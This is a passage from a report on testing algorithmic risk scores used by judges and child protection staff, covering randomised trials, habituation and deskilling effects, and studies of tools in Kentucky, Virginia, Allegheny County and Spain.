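The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs. It was also harsher than the commissioner. This is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable, but any model limited to those inputs would lack the police affidavit and the lawyers' arguments.

Trial data can also help agencies decide when to show a tool. With new crime as the outcome, the best rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues found was to provide the PSA only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. This would have prevented about one error per 100 hearings compared with never providing it.

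### The final results in Dane County

The analyses by Imai and Ben-Michael used interim data. The published paper presents its results as an illustration of the method because they cover only about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. Danser and colleagues summarised the results of the whole trial in January 2024. Decisions again moved modestly towards the PSA's recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45 per cent received a signature bond with the printout and 58 per cent without it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

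These changes did not lead to significantly different outcomes. New criminal activity followed in 28 per cent of cases with the printout and 27 per cent without it. Missed court dates, new violent crimes, days in jail and racial fairness also did not differ significantly.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where rates of missed court dates were similar across the scores. The second is that bail made little difference. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of arrested people. Whatever the commissioner decided, the other 95 per cent would either offend or miss court, or do neither.

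If the second explanation is right, the trial was very unlikely to find an effect on outcomes, however accurate the PSA was. Among 100 people with a score of 5, the printout moves 13 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5 per cent of those 13 are deterred, it prevents 0.65 new crimes. If the usual rate of new crime is 27 per cent, a trial would need more than 70,000 such people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

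The two explanations also call for different responses. A county with a weak tool could look for a better one, but if bail does not deter people, the county should look for something that does before it buys any tool to guide bail decisions.

### Two trials in child protection

Child protection workers receive more reports of possible abuse and neglect than they can investigate. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, three or four teams of about five people met each weekday morning to go through new reports. They looked up each family's history, discussed the case and decided whether to send an investigator, which they did about 30 per cent of the time. About 170 workers took part in the trial.

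The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. It used past child welfare records that the workers could already look up. The team could consult the score for a randomly selected set of families, and did so in at least 73 per cent of decisions about them. The workers could still ignore the score.

The trial had a sample of 4,681. Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which do not depend on what the agency chose to investigate or record. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower in the group with the tool. A broader index of harm, also built from hospital data, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. This small average change reflected fewer children in the worst 1 per cent.

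The teams shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to suffer harm, using the score together with other information. They did not investigate more families overall, or investigate high-scoring children more often. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool drew attention to family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure.

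Grimon and Mills also found that teams with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children much less often, at a similar rate to other low-scoring children, with no clear increase in harm. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income halved, but these changes were not statistically significant. Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample, so the result for them is especially tentative.

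The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills concluded from two kinds of simulation that workers who had the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone, and better than workers would have done if they had been required to investigate every high-scoring child.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who received a risk score as well as the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

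The two agencies seem to have improved in different ways. Northampton County intervened more with the children its tool rated highest, but the Colorado teams did not. Fewer reports may partly reflect more removals, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that neighbours or teachers might report. Injury admissions are better evidence that children were safer, although a 21 per cent reduction in an uncommon event can depend on a few children.

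### Why the results may differ

The most obvious difference between child protection and bail is how much the decision can affect outcomes, which matters because a score can improve outcomes only by changing decisions that affect them. A child protection investigation can uncover abuse and lead to services or removal, while bail in Dane County seems to have altered the behaviour of about one person in 20.

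The child protection workers also had to choose which families to visit. When an agency can investigate only three reports in ten, moving an investigation from a safe child to an endangered one helps without requiring more investigations. The commissioner, by contrast, had no fixed number of bail orders to allocate.

The tools may have differed in quality. Grimon and Mills describe theirs as highly predictive, whereas the PSA did poorly at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County. But accuracy cannot fully explain the benefit in Colorado, because teams there did not investigate high-scoring children more often. The tool probably helped partly by saving them the work of piecing together a family's history in the few minutes they had for each report. Hanson already had a record search on his desktop and two lawyers to point out what mattered, though he valued the PSA for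 showing pending cases that prosecutors sometimes missed.

Another possibility is that teams use scores better than individuals. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams, but the mix of workers on each team was not random, so other differences between the teams may explain this result. The Dane County and Colorado trials differed in all of these possible causes, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one.

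The trials also measured different things with different precision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for research into when tools meaningfully improve judicial decisions. A trial with many judges, some deciding alone and others in panels, would help more with that question than another trial with one commissioner.

### Whether a field trial can come before adoption

A pre-adoption test has to finish before the agency commits to using the tool, but Dane County's trial did not. The county introduced the PSA in April 2017, a month before the trial began, and treated it as part of a larger package of reforms. It hired two full-time staff to calculate the scores, at first partly with a grant from Arnold Ventures. By 2020, more than three years before the trial's final results, it was paying for these positions from its general revenue.

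A field trial could still serve as a pre-adoption test if the agency limited its commitment in advance. A council might authorise the tool in half of cases until a fixed date. Use would then stop unless the council had seen the results and voted to continue. The agency would need to rent the software or borrow staff for the trial period, because permanent contracts and jobs make it harder to stop.

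The agency should also decide beforehand what it will do if the tool makes no difference. Danser and colleagues stress that the PSA caused no harm, which might reassure a county that already uses it. Under Green's burden of proof, the same result would rule out adopting the tool, because the county would be paying two people to produce scores that changed no measured outcome.

Running a trial on real cases is riskier than testing staff on old files, so it makes sense only after such tests have given some reason to expect a benefit. The laboratory tests in Green's procedure might well have shown the Dane County commissioner moving towards the PSA's recommendations, but they could not have shown, as the trial did, that bail had so little effect on what defendants did next.

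### Whether it is fair to randomise information

In Dane County, two people with similar records who were arrested on the same day could be treated differently because one had an even case number. For someone with a score of 5, an even number raised the chance of facing cash bail by 13 percentage points. A person who could not pay might stay in jail as a result, and might reasonably object to being jailed because of a case number.

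The main defence of the trial is that nobody knew whether the printout would help or harm. Introducing it everywhere would have exposed every defendant to the same uncertainty, and the county would have learned less. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) adds that a human expert still makes every decision in such a trial, so nobody is subject to an unproven automated system. Harvard University's ethics board approved the Dane County study, and its designers insisted on a method that would not delay hearings, since a delay could keep people in jail longer.

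This defence weakens as evidence accumulates. If Grimon and Mills's estimate is correct, some children in the control group suffered injuries that the tool would have helped to prevent. The researchers could not have known this at the start, when some states were holding back similar tools for fear of bias. But someone needs the authority to end a trial early if the results cross limits set in advance.

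Consent is harder to resolve, because telling defendants whether the judge saw a score could change their behaviour, and the calculation of errors assumes that it does not. If defendants could opt out, those who agreed might also differ from the rest. An agency could instead announce the trial publicly, explain how it assigns cases, and let the council and groups representing defendants object before it starts. That would give the people affected some say, though not the individual choice that patients normally have in a drug trial.

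None of these arguments would satisfy people who think that a risk score violates defendants' rights, because to them a trial would still violate the rights of half of the defendants. An agency would have to decide whether the score crosses any of Green's red lines before running a trial.

### How long results take

One of the Dane County researchers first interviewed local officials in January 2015, and the summary of the final results appeared nine years later. The trial was meant to cover more than 3,000 hearings a year but covered about 2,200, so the county extended it by six months. The researchers then had to follow defendants for two years. They expected to report in mid-2022 but finished in January 2024.

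Better planning would save some of this time, but selective labels would still make a field trial slow. Given the variation in the Dane County data, a trial would need about 4,200 hearings in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point fall in the error rate. The practitioner test would need less than a third as many decisions (1,247) if every decision were independent, because experts have confirmed the right answer to every case in it. At 2,200 hearings a year, a county like Dane would take nearly four years to fill both groups, before any follow-up.

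Pooling several courts would be faster and would include more judges. The Access to Justice Lab, the Harvard group behind the Dane County trial, had also planned PSA trials in Polk and Linn Counties, Iowa. In 2020, Greiner and colleagues mentioned three other trials the lab had under way in another state, which they did not name. These trials randomised people rather than hearings, so that anyone arrested repeatedly would stay in the same group. In January 2024, Danser and colleagues wrote that the lab was still pursuing randomised studies elsewhere and would report combined results later. Neither account names the counties or gives results, so it is unclear whether the Iowa trials went ahead as planned.

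Child protection trials have been slow too. Grimon and Mills presented preliminary findings from *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* in 2021, when their trial was half finished, and were still revising the full paper in February 2026. They also describe a similar trial at another agency. The pandemic disrupted that trial, and it ended up too small to show whether children were better off.

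An agency can see whether a tool changes decisions as soon as the hearings end, before final outcomes are known. In Dane County, the 5.6-point rise in agreement was detectable in the first year of cases. If a tool hardly changes decisions after several hundred hearings, it is unlikely to change outcomes, and the agency can stop the trial. If decisions do change, the agency still has to wait for outcomes to learn whether they improved, and by then the developer may have updated the software and the judges may have left.

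## How repeated use changes behaviour and distorts trials

An official who sees a risk score every day may come to trust it more, stop reading it, or learn to guess what it will show. Trials that assign the score case by case usually make a no-interference assumption, which means that showing a judge the score in one case does not affect how the judge decides any other case. If the assumption is false, a trial may correctly measure what happens when judges see a score in half of their cases and still mislead an agency that plans to show it in all of them.

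### Whether one hearing affected the next in Dane County

In the Dane County trial, one commissioner decided nearly all of the cases, both with and without the PSA printout. The trial therefore depended on the assumption that seeing the printout in one case did not affect the commissioner's decisions in others. Imai and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable because they analysed only each person's first arrest. That prevents carry-over between hearings for the same defendant, but not between different defendants who appear before the same commissioner.

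They also tested for carry-over across the 274 hearing days by checking whether decisions depended on the share of cases with a printout on the previous hearing day. They found no sign of this (p = 0.71), but cautioned that the test could reliably detect only a large effect. It would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting carry-over only if the odds of a harsher decision were at least about 2.7 times as high after a day when every case had a printout as after a day when none did.

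Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that such a test could miss the problem even with more data, because a judge may respond to how often the printout appears overall. In Dane County, the share of cases with a printout stayed close to half for the whole trial. They found that on days when more cases happened to have a printout, the commissioner agreed with the PSA more often in those cases, but the correlation was only 0.26, and they call the evidence far from conclusive.

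### Three ways a judge might adapt

In Raji and Liu's model, a judge has a default decision for each case. When the tool recommends something else, the judge follows it with probability J. This starts at a baseline b and changes with experience, at a rate a:

- The judge follows the tool more after seeing it more often, so J = b + a × (share of past cases with the score). A judge who values consistency may ignore a score that is only sometimes available.
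- The judge follows the tool less after seeing many high-risk flags, so J = b − a × (share of past cases with a high-risk score shown). A judge may be able to act on only so many warnings.
- The judge follows the tool less after seeing it make mistakes, so J = b − a × (share of past cases in which the score shown proved wrong).

The last version requires judges to find out quickly that a score was wrong. Raji and Liu acknowledge that this does not describe bail, where nobody learns how detained people would have behaved. They suggest that it fits medical diagnosis better.

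An invented example shows how each kind of adaptation affects a trial. Suppose the tool recommends bail 20 percentage points more often than judges order it by default, b is 0.5 and a is 0.4. Half of the scores are high-risk and 30 per cent are wrong. The printout then raises the use of bail by 20 × J percentage points.

| How judges adapt | Effect in a trial that shows the score in half of cases | Effect once judges see it in every case |
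|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 10 points | 10 points |
| Follow it more with exposure | 14 points | 18 points |
| Follow it less after high-risk flags | 8 points | 6 points |
| Follow it less after visible errors | 8.8 points | 7.6 points |

A case-by-case trial can therefore understate or overstate the effect of full adoption, and an agency cannot correct the estimate without knowing how its judges adapt. Raji and Liu recommend studying trials in which the share of cases where a judge sees the score also varies between judges. In the simplest version, some judges always see the score and others never do.

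The researchers applied their models to the 1,891 Dane County cases by dividing them among imaginary judges. In one version, two judges split the cases with printouts equally. In another, one judge handled all the cases with printouts and the other handled none. Switching between these assignments changed the printout's estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men.

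Raji and Liu present the simulation as an illustration of how far an estimate could move if judges behaved as the model assumes. Only 154 of the cases involved non-white women, so a few different decisions can change the estimate for that group a great deal. The simulation also used the commissioner's recorded decisions as his defaults, although he had already seen the printout in half of the cases. The estimated effect on whether decisions were correct typically changed about a tenth as much as the effect on the decisions themselves. It is unclear whether the effect on decisions shrinks or grows when the tool flags more people as high-risk, because the main text reports a smaller effect and the appendix a larger one.

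### Four effects instead of one

Few researchers check whether an algorithm's effect changes with repeated use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials published since January 2023. Every trial included people who used an algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6 per cent) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or continued after people lost access to it. An AI research tool searched for the trials and did the first reading. Wang then corrected its entries, including 36 on this question, so the exact share is uncertain.

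Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four effects. Let Y be the share of correct decisions at a given time among officials with a particular history:

- Y(always): they have had the tool in every case, including the current one.
- Y(never): they have never had it.
- Y(new): they have it now for the first time.
- Y(removed): they had it in every earlier case but do not have it now.

| Effect | Formula | What it measures |
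|---|---|---|
| Global | Y(always) − Y(never) | Full adoption compared with no tool |
| Immediate | Y(new) − Y(never) | The first use of the tool |
| Habituation | Y(always) − Y(new) | What long use adds or takes away |
| Skilling | Y(removed) − Y(never) | How past use changes unaided decisions |

The global effect equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because Y(new) cancels:

[Y(new) − Y(never)] + [Y(always) − Y(new)] = Y(always) − Y(never).

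### How a short pilot can approve a harmful tool

In the earlier invented example, the weaker tool is right in 100 of its 250 disagreements with the judge and wrong in 150. At first the judge defers to the tool mostly when the tool is right, which cuts errors from 300 to 260 per 1,000 cases.

Now suppose automation bias sets in. After a year the judge defers in 90 of the 100 cases where the tool is right and 110 of the 150 where it is wrong, so errors reach 300 − 90 + 110 = 320. If errors rise steadily, and judges who first receive the tool later in the year still start at 260, the effects in percentage points are:

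| Months of use | Errors per 1,000 | Immediate | Habituation | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 275 | +4.0 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 6 | 290 | +4.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 |
| 9 | 305 | +4.0 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 320 | +4.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

A three-month pilot would find an average improvement of about 3 points, and the agency would probably adopt the tool. The benefit would be gone after eight months, and the tool would do harm from then on.

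A longer trial would not necessarily detect this. Over the full year the judge averages 290 errors per 1,000, so a trial that reported only the average would still show a 1-point improvement. A trial that showed the tool in half of each judge's cases could show a larger one. If automation bias grows with the number of cases in which a judge sees the tool, it would develop half as fast, and the trial would show an improvement of 2.5 points. The agency has to give some judges the tool in every case and report their results month by month to foresee the harm.

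Growing reliance can also help. In Wang and Baiocchi's own model of automation bias, whether people agree with the tool does not depend on whether it is right. Under that assumption, relying more on any tool that is right more than half the time improves decisions, and a case-by-case trial understates the benefit. The invented judge does worse because the tool is more likely to be wrong when the judge disagrees with it. It is right in 65 per cent of all cases but only 40 per cent of those where they disagree.

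The remedy depends on whether a tool helps or harms at first and how that changes with use. When a tool helps at first and the benefit shrinks, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular retraining, or showing the tool only in cases where people are likely to find it useful. They also recommend interviews, because officials may be relying on it too much or ignoring it. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia, for example, used risk scores less over time. When a tool does harm at first but results improve with use, an agency that relied on a short pilot would wrongly reject it. Officials can practise on realistic cases before using such a tool on real ones.

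### Giving and withdrawing the tool at staggered times

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. It randomly assigns officials to always have the tool, never have it, gain it at a set time or lose it at a set time. A year divided into quarters needs eight groups:

| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
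| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Gains it in quarter 2 | – | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Gains it in quarter 3 | – | – | Tool | Tool |
| Gains it in quarter 4 | – | – | – | Tool |
| Loses it in quarter 2 | Tool | – | – | – |
| Loses it in quarter 3 | Tool | Tool | – | – |
| Loses it in quarter 4 | Tool | Tool | Tool | – |

The habituation effect is the difference in quarter 4, the last quarter, between the group that has always had the algorithm and the group that has just gained it. The skilling effect is the difference in that quarter between the group that has just lost the algorithm and the group that never had it. Groups are compared within the same quarter so that changes in the caseload are not mistaken for changes in behaviour.

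With T periods, the basic design needs at least 2T officials, which is 8 for quarterly changes over a year and 24 for monthly ones. Wang and Baiocchi's formula for the most efficient division requires 12 for quarterly changes. These minimums only ensure that every group has someone in it, and with one person in each, ordinary differences between judges could easily hide the tool's effect.

Measuring the effects takes many more people. Suppose an agency wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 6-point habituation effect in the last quarter of the example. In that quarter, each official decides 100 cases for which experts have confirmed the answers, and the correlation between one official's decisions is 0.05, as in the practitioner test specified earlier. It would need about 54 officials in each of the two groups it compares, and about 360 in the whole trial. The median trial in Wang and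 Baiocchi's review had 89 decision-makers.

A bail trial would be harder still, because it would need about 4,200 hearings in each of two groups to detect even a 5-point change in errors. All 8,400 hearings would have to take place in the final quarter, when Dane County would hold only about 550.

Wang and Baiocchi's simulations show when the staggered design is worth its lower precision. Randomising case by case estimates the average global effect more precisely, but with bias. In their model of automation bias, long use made people more likely to agree with the tool. When the increase was 20 percentage points, the staggered design was more accurate overall with about 175 or more decision-makers. The threshold was about 833 for a 10-point increase and about 3,678 for a 5-point increase. For a trial of typical size, randomising case by case may therefore come closer to the true average, although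 it cannot separate the other three effects without further assumptions.

The staggered design also assumes that officials do not influence each other. Judges in the same courthouse may discuss the tool, and one judge's decisions may leave fewer places in jail or on a supervision programme for another judge's defendants. An agency might then have to assign whole courthouses to the groups instead of individual judges, which a single court could not do.

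### Measuring loss of skill

Officials sometimes have to decide without a tool, for example when the software fails or the agency cancels the contract. They also need their own skill to notice when the tool is wrong. A negative skilling effect means that past use of the tool has made their unaided decisions worse.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced the software, and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. They may have lost skill, but a change in patients or season could also explain the fall.

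*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more across 5,013 examinations.

| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
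| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly afterwards. But for the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a detection rate as low as about 23 per cent, which would be a fall almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

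The Norwegian study had no group that never used the software, so it cannot separate the software's effect from that of ordinary practice. The less experienced doctors had gained many more months of experience by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) explains that this comparison group matters because someone who does worse after losing a useful tool may simply miss its help, and not have become less skilled. The paper also describes an experiment in which medical trainees received advice from a biased AI. When the trainees later worked alone, they repeated the AI's systematic mistake but were slightly more accurate on the kind of cases it had got right. An agency that measured only overall accuracy could miss such a bias, so it should also record each type of error.

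Past use of the tool can also improve unaided decisions, as it seemed to for Green and Chen's lay participants. Whether it helps or harms, it distorts a case-by-case trial, because the tool has already influenced the people making the "unaided" decisions.

### What a smaller agency could test

An agency with many officials could simplify the staggered design by making only one switch. It would randomly give half of its officials the tool for 11 months, then in the twelfth month take it from half of those who have it and give it to half of those who do not. This creates the four groups needed to calculate every effect at the end of the year. Under the assumptions used above, with 100 checked decisions per official in the final month, this design would need about 216 officials instead of 360.

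If the agency needs only the global effect, it can skip the switch and compare officials who always have the tool with those who never do. Wang and Baiocchi recommend considering this when there are few decision-makers. The agency should still report results by month, because a shrinking benefit is a warning even when the trial cannot show why it is shrinking.

An agency can check for loss of skill more cheaply with old case files. Officials could decide 30 files before the launch and another 30 a year later, both times without the tool, and experts would confirm the correct answers. Half of the officials should receive the two sets in the opposite order, so that a harder set does not look like a loss of skill. With about 32 officials, the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in errors from 30 to 36 per cent, if their skills changed by similar amounts.

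A court with one commissioner cannot run any of these trials alone, because it has nobody to put in the other groups. It could join a trial with other courts, or copy the Norwegian study by recording decisions before, during and after a period with the tool. With those records, the court could detect a large change in the commissioner's decisions, but could not tell whether the tool caused it. The period with the tool should last long enough for habits to form, which in the invented example means longer than eight months.

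## Studies of risk scores already in use

Most evidence about how officials use risk scores comes from agencies that adopted a tool and later let researchers study it. These studies often cover more officials and longer periods than the randomised trials do, but few have a randomly assigned comparison group. They also help researchers evaluate pre-adoption tests, by showing which surprises a cheaper test might have revealed beforehand.

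### Kentucky's recommendation to release

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 recommended that judges release people at low or moderate risk without requiring money. The state already scored risk with a checklist worth up to 24 points, on which 14 or more counted as high risk. A court employee phoned the judge within a day of each booking and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes. Before the law, the employee could choose whether to mention the risk level; afterward, mentioning it was compulsory. Judges could still require money from people at low or moderate risk if they gave a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

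Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that pretrial release would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by 4. The Intercept (2020), drawing on Stevenson's research, reported that release without having to post bail rose by 13 points in the first months, and that more than half of this gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Release without bail probably rose more than release overall because some people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

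The law changed several things at once, so these figures measure their combined effect. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Albright first compared people at low or moderate risk, whom the recommendation covered, with people at high risk, whom it did not. The rate of release without money bail, initially 31 per cent in the low- and moderate-risk group, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group.

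The next step was to compare people just below the line between moderate and high risk with people just above it. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Part of that gap came from the words "moderate" and "high", and part from the larger share of people above the line with past felony convictions. These differences had already produced a gap of 6.5 points before the law. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Among people just above the line, 16 per cent avoided money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 per cent on their rate.

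Some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law required it, which would inflate this estimate. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides, and estimated that judges had used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases before the law. Adjusting for the remaining cases puts the recommendation's effect at 30 to 40 per cent. The adjustment is rough because less than three months of the data came from before the law.

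Most judges therefore learned nothing new about risk from the recommendation, but it still changed their decisions. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation would shift part of the blame to the legislature if someone they released committed a crime. The data are consistent with this, but judges may also have read the recommendation as an instruction, or found it easier to comply than to give a reason for not doing so. Whatever the cause, an agency's test should include one group of officials who see only the score and another who also see the recommendation.

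Kentucky could have foreseen the judges' resistance from its own records. Before the law, judges released people without requiring money in 32 per cent of cases, and the law recommended it for about 90 per cent. A cutoff that matched existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14. If the 15-percentage-point rise is right, judges still required money in about 54 per cent of the cases where the law recommended against it. Old records could not have shown how much judges would change their decisions, but an experiment with hypothetical cases could have given an estimate. Only a test lasting years would have shown how much of the gain would fade.

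### Unequal departures by race

Albright also found that Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises a 2019 paper by Albright that traces the wider racial gap after the law to judges overriding low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants, and to judges in whiter counties following the recommendations more.

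The second source can widen the gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants identically. Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and its judges respond to the recommendation by releasing an additional 20 per cent of each group without bail. Another county has 50 of each, and its judges change nothing. In the two counties combined, the share released without bail rises by 13 percentage points for white defendants and 3 for Black defendants.

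A test in which judges read files that are identical except for the defendant's race could detect unequal treatment by individual judges. It would miss the difference between counties unless the agency recruited judges from across the state and reported which judges followed the tool in each county.

### Virginia's plan to divert low-risk offenders

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of jail and prison. In their 2018 brief, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that full compliance would have increased diversion from incarceration by up to 25 per cent, but the actual rate fell from 34 to 33 per cent.

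Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe later work in which Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that the people whom judges locked up would have reoffended as often as people with the same score whom judges released. If judges locked some of them up because of worrying facts that the score leaves out, reoffending would have risen more than in the simulation.

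Defendants' age, marital status, employment and race helped to predict how judges departed from the tool. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. The tool's influence also declined over the years.

Virginia could have learned a good deal by surveying its judges before 2003. A later survey found them divided over whether risk belongs in sentencing at all, and their use of the score varied widely. The state could also have asked judges to sentence people in old case files with and without the score. Selective labels, which make most tests in criminal courts difficult, would not have mattered much, because the state's first question was whether diversion would increase. The sentences alone would have shown that, regardless of what defendants did later.

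### Which judges' overrides help

Frequent overrides do no harm if judges are usually right to override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) examined whether they are in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to introduce a pretrial tool. Judges there receive cases at random, so they see similar defendants and differ mainly in how many they release. The researchers compared misconduct among the people each judge released with the misconduct expected if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. This required estimating how detained people would have behaved if released.

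Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the number of judges as 62, so about six did better.

The researchers then collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances. These facts helped a model predict the decisions of the successful judges but not those of the others. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address does little to predict misbehavior before trial.

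A pre-adoption test of ordinary size could show that overrides do harm on average, but it could not identify the six. A court would need about 195 overrides with known answers from a single judge to distinguish one whose overrides are right 60 per cent of the time from one who is guessing, and the practitioner test specified earlier gives each official only 30 cases in total. A smaller test could still show which facts mislead judges, and the court could warn all of them about those facts before launch.

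Judges' use of a tool also depends on public scrutiny. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* similarly found that judges under public scrutiny used scores selectively. A test on old files would not reproduce an election campaign, and a field trial could capture a campaign's effect only if it ran during one. An agency that tested in a year without an election might underestimate how often its judges would detain people on the tool's advice.

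### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool began showing scores from 1 to 20 to the staff who answer the county's child welfare hotline and decide which reports to investigate. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that faulty database queries had been returning zeros in place of some facts about families, so staff had seen some wrong scores.

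De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores staff saw. Staff investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after launch, but the tool changed which ones they chose. Among reports that should have been labelled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of the reports that carried the label and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake, so they did not follow it blindly. They did better with scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of families whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. After these investigations, the county offered services to more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second.

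De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to disagree with an algorithm can guard against its errors. The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim, because staff still investigated more than half of the families the tool had wrongly labelled, though some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons the score did not capture.

The recalculated scores may also make the staff's judgment look better than it was. Records change as a case develops, for example when someone identifies a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation led to a change that raised the recalculated score, staff would appear to have spotted a risk that the tool had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that these changes affected scores less than the fault did, but one of their findings is hard to explain without them. Staff investigated the highest-risk reports at about the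 same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. A low displayed score could not have prompted those investigations, so if they too became more common after launch, something else was responsible. Staff may have learned from earlier scores what to look for, as Green and Chen's participants seemed to.

It probably helped that staff could look up the correct facts in the county's own database and had done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. They also note that the screen showed no explanation of the score. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, but it might also have discouraged staff from opening the records.

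De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. Judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly high. An agency therefore cannot assume that its staff will catch errors in both directions.

Allegheny County could probably have found the fault in a silent run by recalculating a sample of live scores from the original records. To learn how staff would respond to wrong scores, it could have put some in old reports and asked staff to decide those reports again. The accident is especially informative because it showed how staff responded to wrong scores in live reports of child abuse, where introducing them deliberately would be unethical.

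Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied how staff at the same hotline affected racial gaps over four years. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under the algorithm alone, but was 9 points under the staff's actual decisions. In interviews, staff said they looked at a family's whole situation and made allowances for information the tool could not take into account.

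This comparison is with a policy the county never used. De-Arteaga and colleagues found little change from the period before the tool, with staff investigating slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children. A silent run would let an agency compare the algorithm with its unaided staff in this way, but the agency would still have to find out whether a smaller racial gap in investigations left any children in danger.

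### Police and prison staff in Spain

Two Spanish tools are common examples of heavy reliance on risk scores. VioGén, which the Interior Ministry runs, helps police judge the danger to people who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a questionnaire, the system assigns a risk level, and that level determines what protection the police provide. According to a 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation, officers keep the system's level in 95 per cent of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and violence, and these assessments inform decisions on leave and parole. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the tool in 3.2 per cent of cases.

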